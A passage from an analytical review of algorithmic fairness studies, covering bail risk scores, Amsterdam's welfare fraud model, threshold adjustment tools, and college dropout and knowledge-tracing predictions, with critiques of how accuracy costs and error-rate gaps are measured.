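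An agency that is not allowed to use group membership in its decisions therefore can't count on the favourable result. It would have to use one of the methods that failed here or find a better one.

### Bail in Broward County

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) had reached a much less encouraging conclusion about bail in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. They used ProPublica's records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County and trained their own model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. They required every rule they compared to detain 30% of defendants.

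The rule that prevents the most violent crime uses one threshold for everyone. It would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among those with no later arrest for violence, it would detain 32% and 14%. Three fairness conditions had these estimated costs:

| Condition | Rise in violent crime by released defendants | Detainees whom the single threshold would release |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
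| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

Applied to all 3,377 defendants, equal false positive rates would mean jailing about 140 lower-risk people and releasing as many higher-risk ones.

The bail result and the result from the four programmes look further apart than they are because they are reported in different units. Suppose 10% of the released defendants, about 236 people, would be arrested for violence under the single threshold. A 7% rise would add 17 arrests. The courts would then make 17 fewer correct detentions out of 1,013, which would lower precision by 1.6 percentage points, compared with less than one point in the four programmes. The bail result would have caused less alarm if it had been reported as precision, though 17 violent crimes are more serious than a few wasted outreach visits.

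The rest of the difference probably comes from the share of people selected and the fairness conditions tested. Detaining 30% of defendants reaches much further down the ranking than helping 3% of El Salvador's students. With 600 places, enough for 30% of the students, the student example loses nothing under equal true positive rates and about eight points under either equal false positive rates or equal flagging rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues tested the last two conditions but not equal true positive rates, so their figures don't show how large the loss would be under that condition in Broward County.

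The groups in Broward County also differ widely in estimated risk, partly because Black defendants have more prior arrests. A single threshold therefore detains Black defendants more than twice as often as white defendants, and equalizing the rates requires swapping many detained defendants for released ones. The model ranked defendants about equally well in both groups, so poor prediction for one group doesn't explain the gap.

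Finally, the bail estimates are averages over 100 random splits of the same records, which makes small losses easy to detect. The four programmes' lists were tested on later cohorts, where precision varies for reasons unrelated to fairness. Lamba and colleagues think this variation hides any small loss. That gives an agency good reason not to worry about a loss of half a point, but it doesn't show that the loss is zero.

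Neither study measured what happened to anyone after a real decision. The bail figures also use arrests for violence to measure violence, so they have the problems of biased labels described earlier.

### One threshold method on eight datasets

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, September 2026) reports a broader test. It applied a Fairlearn tool that chooses a separate threshold for each group to seven datasets, covering crime, income, law students, two kinds of loans, healthcare and a school maths course. The test used the law-school data twice, making eight evaluations, each with two or three models, for a total of 21 cases.

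Narla ran the tool once for demographic parity and once for equalized odds. The table counts the cases in which each run narrowed the gap it was supposed to narrow, according to how large that gap was at the start:

| Starting gap | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20 points | 9 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| 5 to 20 points | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Below 5 points | 1 of 4 | 1 of 3 |

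Narla concludes from the demographic parity results that the tool tends to narrow the gap where it is large and widen it where groups are already nearly equal. In the three cases that got worse under demographic parity, the increases were small, from 0.9 to 3.1 points, from 0.5 to 1.6 and from 1.8 to 1.9. The increase was more serious in one case under equalized odds, where the gap in a model of farm-loan defaults grew from 7 to 18 points.

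Four of the five failures among the large demographic parity gaps become successes when groups of fewer than 30 people are excluded, so the failures have more to do with how the gap is measured than with the thresholds. Narla defines the gap as the difference between the flagging rates of the most and least flagged groups, however small those groups are. The COMPAS test data include one Native American defendant, so that group's rate can only be 0% or 100%.

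The fifth model, a random forest, had memorized its training data. The tool chose thresholds using those same records, on which the model seemed perfect, and the gap in the maths course rose from 24 to 36 points. When Narla chose the thresholds using records the model had not seen, the gap fell to under one point. An agency can avoid both problems at little expense by setting a minimum group size and keeping some records out of training.

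The accuracy losses are harder to interpret. Narla could calculate them for five of the eight evaluations, and they ranged from about zero to 16 percentage points. On the law-school data, three models narrowed the demographic parity gap by nearly the same amount, but two lost 15 or 16 points of accuracy and the third lost one. The healthcare models lost 7 to 13 points, and the crime and income models lost at most 3.5.

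These figures combine the effect of the fairness condition with the effect of a different accuracy measure. The original models were tuned for ordinary accuracy, while the tool chose thresholds for balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. Only 5% of borrowers in the farm-loan data default, so under balanced accuracy a missed default counts as much as 19 false alarms. The tool therefore raised the share of borrowers predicted to default from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, and it would have flagged many more people even without a fairness condition.

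One consumer loan model shows how a fairness constraint can appear to succeed without benefiting the poorest borrowers. Before the constraint, the model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Afterwards the rates were almost equal, because the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every group, twice the actual default rate.

Narla did not test a model with thresholds chosen for balanced accuracy and no fairness condition, which would have separated the effects of the two changes. The 16 points therefore cannot be attributed to the fairness condition alone. Cruz and Hardt held the objective fixed, so their comparison remains better evidence of how much fairness constraints reduce accuracy.

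### Amsterdam's welfare check

All of these results come from old records. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations still exist of systems that public bodies actually use. One of the best documented is Amsterdam's, because the city gave journalists its code and test results.

From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, and more than half of their investigations find nothing wrong. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

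The city wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly, so it compared the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, not the false positive rate. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that analysed the model, published these figures for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 14% | 18% |
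| False positive rate | 26% | 44% |
| Precision | 60% | 67% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse by three of these measures, but flagged applicants were more often wrongly flagged if they were Dutch, a pattern similar to that found with COMPAS. The gap was larger between applicants with non-Western and Western nationalities, with the non-Western group almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged.

The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among past applicants with real problems in their files, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and it did the opposite among applicants without problems. In a new test, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of both groups, but the gap in precision between them grew. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and others, which the city had not checked, also grew.

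*Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, still says that the city's welfare model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

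Both advantages disappeared when the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model in the summer of 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications with problems. It was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In the first tests, non-Dutch applicants and men had fared worse. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending an estimated €500,000 on development and €35,000 on consultants.

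The model probably flagged too many people because its training data led it to overestimate risk in the general population. More than half of the past investigations in that data had found a problem, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A higher threshold would have removed much of the excess.

Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. Overcorrection alone doesn't account for it, because the reweighted model had treated the nationalities about equally in testing and the city never adjusted for gender. Chance may have contributed. If half of the applications came from women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%. That gap is 2.2 points, and a gap of up to three points could easily be random in a pilot of that size.

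Amsterdam's model became less fair and less accurate at the same time, so it doesn't show that fairness reduced accuracy. It also shows that a single successful test guarantees little. The Kansas adjustment kept Black and white people near parity over several later cohorts, which is stronger evidence than Amsterdam had when it began using Smart Check on real applicants.

Stopping the model did not end the unequal treatment either. The city went back to its caseworkers, and its own analysis found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Both groups had also fared worse in the pilot.

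## Measured costs in education

In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024) measured how predictions of who will finish college go wrong for different racial groups, and tested four remedies.

Gándara and colleagues used data from a national survey that followed US students who were in tenth grade in 2002. The dataset has 15,244 students and 27 predictors, including grades and family background. They trained four common types of model on 30 random splits of the data to predict whether students who attended a four-year college had a bachelor's degree eight years after they were due to finish high school. They left students with missing values out of the main results. The models were about equally accurate, at 77% on average.

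The first three rows of this table give the graduation rates and a random forest's errors. The other rows are derived from these.

| | White | Asian | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who graduate | 72% | 73% | 56% | 63% |
| Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | 12% | 6% | 19% | 21% |
| Non-graduates wrongly predicted to succeed | 65% | 73% | 33% | 28% |
| Accuracy | 73% | 76% | 75% | 76% |
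| Accuracy of predicting that everyone graduates | 72% | 73% | 56% | 63% |
| Predictions of failure that are correct | 53% | 63% | 74% | 66% |

The models' overall accuracy is about the same in every group and lowest for White students. These accuracies are approximate and imply a figure of about 74% across all students, slightly below the reported average. Gándara and colleagues conclude that the models are less accurate for Black and Hispanic students, which is true among graduates. The model is also much more informative about Black and Hispanic students. For White students it is barely more accurate than predicting that everyone will graduate, while for Black students it is 19 percentage points more accurate.

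The harm depends on what the model is used to decide. In admissions, it would wrongly count against Black and Hispanic applicants more often. In a support programme, it would miss about two thirds of the White students who need help and nearly three quarters of the Asian students, compared with about a third of the Black students. Gándara and colleagues also note that biased predictions can direct more support to the groups they underrate, but warn that this can encourage people to see those students as deficient.

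### Four remedies for graduation predictions

Two of the remedies change the training data. Reweighting gives more weight to graduates from groups with lower graduation rates, and a "disparate impact remover" shifts the other variables until their distributions overlap between groups. The third, the reductions method, trains the model under a constraint. The fourth, a meta-fair classifier, searches for the best classifier under a chosen fairness condition.

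Reweighting the random forest hardly changed the gaps. The disparate impact remover narrowed them, especially for Black students. The reductions method did best, narrowing them on all four fairness measures. None of the three methods closed the gaps, and they lowered accuracy by one or two points at most.

One likely reason is that every remedy divided students into two racial groups, with White and Asian students in one and everyone else in the other. A model can satisfy a constraint on those two groups while its error rates still differ between Black and Hispanic students. Gándara and colleagues also left out post-processing, partly because they thought colleges would be reluctant to change finished predictions. Their conclusion that common remedies are generally ineffective therefore doesn't cover separate thresholds for each group, the method that performed best in Cruz and Hardt's large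 comparison.

The meta-fair classifier reportedly raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points while also narrowing gaps in error rates. That would take accuracy from 77% to between 87% and 94%, removing between two fifths and three quarters of the errors. Four tuned models of different types had reached about the same accuracy with the same variables, so the gain probably didn't come from a constraint correcting badly flawed training. An error in the test is more likely, such as giving the classifier access to the outcomes it was supposed to predict. A college shouldn't expect this gain unless someone reproduces it on new students.

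### Students who disappear from the adviser's list

Many colleges buy early warning systems from vendors, so they can adjust the predictions but not the model. *Fairness Theatre*, published in September 2026, tests six such adjustments on records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. The researchers could not run the adjustments on the vendor's system, so they trained a replica on the college's data to predict whether new students will complete their programme in the time allowed. They tested the replica on 42,138 students.

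One adjustment was the bias-score method of Chen, Klochkov and Liu, which changes predictions where doing so removes the most unfairness for the accuracy lost. The goal was equal opportunity by gender. Because the study treats success as the positive outcome, this means the model correctly predicts success for the same share of successful students in each group, and the adjustment allowed a gap of at most five points.

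| | Women: before, after | Men: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Successful students predicted to succeed | 97%, 99.8% | 93%, 99.5% |
| Unsuccessful students predicted to succeed | 56%, 84% | 41%, 73% |
| Students flagged for an adviser | 12%, 4% | 23%, 9% |

The adjustment met its goal by taking 4,842 students off the advisers' list, and accuracy fell from about 84% to 79%. The published rates imply that about 3,400 of those students did not complete their programme. A dashboard with only the equal opportunity gap would show an improvement.

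The gap between women and men was initially only 3.5 points, already within the limit. A third group, students of unknown gender, probably caused the change, because the model correctly identified only 67% of the successful students in it. The test data included 42 students from this group, about 18 of them successful. The method seems to have closed the gap by predicting success for nearly everyone. It changed no predictions when applied to age, where every gap was already below five points.

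Two other adjustments widened the gap in predicted success between international and domestic students because the researchers had set them to favour the smaller group, which was international students. The model already predicted success for 92% of international students, compared with 76% of domestic students. One adjustment changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the share of unsuccessful international students the model missed rose from 56% to 77%. When the researchers set the other to favour the group with the lower predicted success rate, the gap fell from 16 points to 9, but the model missed more of the domestic students who needed help.

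A further adjustment gave each group its own threshold so that the model flagged about half of every group. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. This overload results from the researchers' choice to flag half of each group. Separate thresholds could have equalised the groups at about 18%, the share of students the unadjusted replica flagged. The study is good evidence that a badly specified adjustment can do serious damage, but it didn't test separate thresholds that equalise error rates while keeping the list the same length, as Rodolfa and colleagues did in El Salvador.

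*Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines* (McConvey, Das and colleagues, April 2026) examines predictions without trying to correct them. It also uses a replica, of the system at Centennial College. Both papers build on the same earlier fieldwork, so this is apparently the same college and not independent evidence.

The replica was slightly more accurate for domestic women (84%) than for domestic men (81%), but it missed 32% of the women who were unsuccessful, compared with 23% of the men. Age made a larger difference. The replica missed 61% of unsuccessful domestic students aged 36 to 40, but only 20% of those aged 19 or 20. Older students complete their programmes more often, so the model gives them higher scores, which makes those who struggle harder to identify.

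The college shows advisers risk tiers instead of scores. It labels the lowest-scoring 23% of students high risk, the next 27% medium risk and the rest low risk. McConvey and colleagues argue that these tiers amplify unequal predictions and turn them into policy. Among unsuccessful students, 74% of men and 63% of women were labelled high risk, a gap of 11 points. But the model's yes-or-no predictions already had gaps of eight or nine points between men and women, so by this measure the tiers added only about two points.

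They also report poor calibration in the medium tier, where the mean squared error was 0.18, compared with 0.04 in the low-risk tier. This comparison doesn't show miscalibration, because the medium tier covers students with a chance of success between about 39% and 80%, and even a perfectly calibrated score in that range has a squared error of 0.16 to 0.25. Their objection to the label "medium risk" is stronger, because the label suggests that a student needs a moderate amount of help, when it often means that the model can't predict whether the student will succeed.

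### AUC, ABROCA and what pupils have learned

All of these results depend on the chosen threshold. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures a model across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Comparing AUC between groups can hide large differences. In the two-group student example, AUC is 0.75 in both groups, even though the classifier finds 90% of dropouts in A and 60% in B. B's ROC curve is higher at low false positive rates and A's is higher after that, so the differences cancel. ABROCA, short for absolute between-ROC area, prevents this by adding up the distance between the curves regardless of which is higher:

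ABROCA = ∫ |ROC(A, x) − ROC(B, x)| dx, for x from 0 to 1

Here ROC(A, x) is A's true positive rate when its false positive rate is x. In the example, ABROCA is 0.115. A value of 0 means the curves coincide. The measure doesn't show which group is worse off or how large the gap is at the threshold a school uses.

*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) used ABROCA to audit knowledge-tracing models, which estimate what a pupil has learned by predicting whether the pupil will answer the next question correctly. Learning software can use these models to decide when a pupil has mastered a skill and can stop practising it. The audit covers four types of neural network on two datasets: 15.9 million answers to maths questions on the Eedi platform, and about 167,000 assignments from the Open University in Britain.

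On the maths data, all four networks predicted less well for pupils eligible for free school meals, a common sign of poverty in Britain. AUC was about two points lower for these pupils than for others, and ABROCA was 0.018 to 0.023. Prediction quality was almost the same across genders on the maths data, but predictions on the Open University data were less accurate for women.

Dang and colleagues then tried two remedies. One reweighted the training examples. The other, adversarial training, adds a second network that tries to guess each student's group from the first network's internal calculations, and trains the first to make that impossible. Each cell gives AUC, followed by ABROCA, for a basic network (DKT) and a more complex one (AKT):

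| Data, groups and network | No remedy | Reweighting | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, free school meals, DKT | 0.765, 0.018 | 0.764, 0.018 | 0.759, 0.018 |
| Maths, free school meals, AKT | 0.807, 0.023 | 0.806, 0.023 | 0.800, 0.023 |
| Open University, gender, DKT | 0.840, 0.018 | 0.840, 0.018 | 0.838, 0.018 |
| Open University, gender, AKT | 0.839, 0.019 | 0.838, 0.020 | 0.711, 0.004 |

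The remedies left the gap almost unchanged except in the last cell, where ABROCA improved but AUC fell from 0.839 to 0.711. That improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.20). Weaker adversarial training preserved accuracy but didn't reduce the gap.

This failure is not very surprising, because neither remedy is designed to bring the ROC curves together. Reweighting removes the link between group and outcome in the training data, and adversarial training hides the group. If a model predicts less well for poorer pupils because their answers are harder to predict or their records contain less data, neither remedy supplies the missing information. Separate thresholds wouldn't reduce ABROCA either, since they only select a different point on each group's curve. They could still narrow the gap in error rates at a particular threshold (about nine points on the maths data), but Dang and colleagues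 did not test them.

AKT, the most accurate network on the maths data, also had the largest gap between groups, measured by ABROCA. AKT estimates the difficulty of each question, and when Dang and colleagues removed that component, both the extra accuracy and the extra gap disappeared. They write that disadvantaged pupils "pay part of the bill" for the accuracy, but overall AUC rose by at least four points while the gap grew by half a point, so predictions for poorer pupils almost certainly improved too, only by slightly less. Going back to the simpler network to narrow the gap would be levelling down, because predictions would almost certainly get worse for both groups.

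### Remedies that preserve calibration

In *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs*, Opoku, Pei and Xing (2025) used Open University data to predict whether 25,690 students would pass a course, and compared groups by gender, age, disability and neighbourhood deprivation. Two simple remedies, reweighting and the disparate impact remover, generally narrowed the gaps between groups, while balanced accuracy stayed at about 0.78.

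The size of any accuracy loss is uncertain, because the study's main results for the uncorrected model imply a balanced accuracy of about 0.745, below the figure after correction. The models also used each student's total clicks and average mark, which are complete only at the end of a course, so the results are weak evidence of how much accuracy a college would lose by correcting early warnings. Opoku and colleagues want to identify at-risk students equally often in every group, but they appear to code passing as the positive outcome. If so, their equal opportunity measure compares how often the model recognises students who pass.

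A method that adjusts scores while keeping them calibrated did much worse. For age, disability and deprivation, it lowered accuracy and left larger gaps than the other remedies. It is based on the method of Pleiss and colleagues, which replaces some students' scores with their group's average. This can equalise average scores but make yes-or-no predictions less equal. For example, if 57% of a group pass, every student given the average score is predicted to pass at a threshold of 0.5, including those who were clearly going to fail.

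The same kind of adjustment can be useful when a college works with the scores themselves. *Predicting Early Dropout* (Karimi-Haghighi, Castillo and colleagues, 2021) predicted university dropout from information available at enrolment, with an AUC of about 0.77. Its scores were calibrated, and the risk of missing a future dropout was similar across groups. False alarms, measured by the average risk score of students who stayed, were less equal. An adjustment reduced that gap without affecting calibration. This fits Pleiss and colleagues' finding that a calibrated score can sometimes equalise one kind of error.

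### Should the model know a student's race?

Removing race from a model's inputs is the simplest remedy, and it usually changes little. Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021), in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, tested this at a large US public university with 93,457 residential students and 24,198 online ones. They trained models on earlier cohorts to predict which students would not return after a year, then tested them on students who entered in 2018. They compared versions with and without four inputs: gender, minority status, financial need and whether a student was the first in the family to attend college.

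Including sensitive attributes did not affect overall performance and made the predictions only marginally fairer. According to Gándara and colleagues, a 2021 study of community colleges in Virginia also found that leaving out these attributes changed accuracy by less than 1%.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion but is much weaker. *Balancing Act* (Cheng, Pei and Liu, 2025) predicted which of 215 high school students would score below 3 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement statistics exam. Once the models had data from the first assignment, removing race as a predictor made no significant difference to accuracy or fairness.

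Removing race has so little effect for two reasons. Other records, such as grades and financial need, often carry much of the same information. Error rates can also differ between groups even if the model makes no use of group membership, as in the two-group example.

Including group membership in a model helps when the same record predicts different risks for different groups. If students with many absences had a 60% risk in group A and a 40% risk in group B, a model that didn't know the group would understate the risk in A and overstate it in B. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer to include protected attributes, but the benefit they found is small enough that a college could reasonably leave race out for legal reasons or to avoid labelling students by it. The college would still need to record race to check the error rates for each group.

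### Gaps measured on a handful of students

Fairness is also hard to measure in a dataset as small as the one Cheng and colleagues used. Only 11.6% of the 215 students, or about 25, were neither White nor Asian. A quarter of all the students went into the test data, so about six of those tested came from this group. If two of those six were at risk, changing the prediction for one of them would move the group's true positive rate by 50 percentage points, whereas the study treats a gap below 20 points as acceptable.

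The paper's statistical tests compare averages over four models that made predictions about the same few students. A small p-value therefore shows that the models behaved alike, but not that other students would have the same gap.

Cheng and colleagues duplicated the records of students from the smaller group until the groups were equal in size, which raised accuracy but did not make predictions fairer. The order of their steps suggests that they did this before setting aside the test data. If so, copies of the same records were probably in both the training and test data, and the models could score well by memorizing them. Using a separate threshold for each group then narrowed most gaps and slightly lowered accuracy, but this was tested on the same balanced data, so it is weak evidence of how much accuracy would fall for new students.

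ABROCA also tends to be too high for small groups, which Dang and colleagues credit Borchers and Baker with demonstrating in 2025. The measure counts every difference between two ROC curves as positive, so random differences can't cancel. Two groups with identical underlying curves will almost always have an ABROCA above zero, and it tends to be larger when there are fewer students. When Dang and colleagues randomly shuffled the group labels within each maths skill, the median ABROCA was 0.018, compared with 0.029 for the correct labels. The shuffled median was as large as the real gap that three of the four networks had across all skills.

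A college can use this kind of label shuffling to check whether a gap could be due to chance. It calculates the gap for its real groups, reassigns the labels at random a few hundred times, and counts how often the shuffled groups show a gap at least as large. A college that checks many groups should expect some false alarms. Dang and colleagues ran 44 such tests, and at the usual 5% level about two would look significant even if no gaps existed. After they corrected for the number of tests, the differences by age at the Open University were no longer significant.

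The definition of success can also leave very few students on one side of the cutoff. The Open University's pass mark is 40, but about 96% of assignments in the test data reach it, so Dang and colleagues used 70 instead. At 70, the gender gap was significant in all four networks before correction for multiple tests. At 60 it was not significant in any of them, and at 40 it was significant again and about twice as large as at 70. However, the comparison at 40 uses only about 1,100 failed assignments, from a test set of 29,000. A college checking whether its predictions are fair should therefore choose its definition of success before it looks at the gaps, and pool several years of data if a group has few students.
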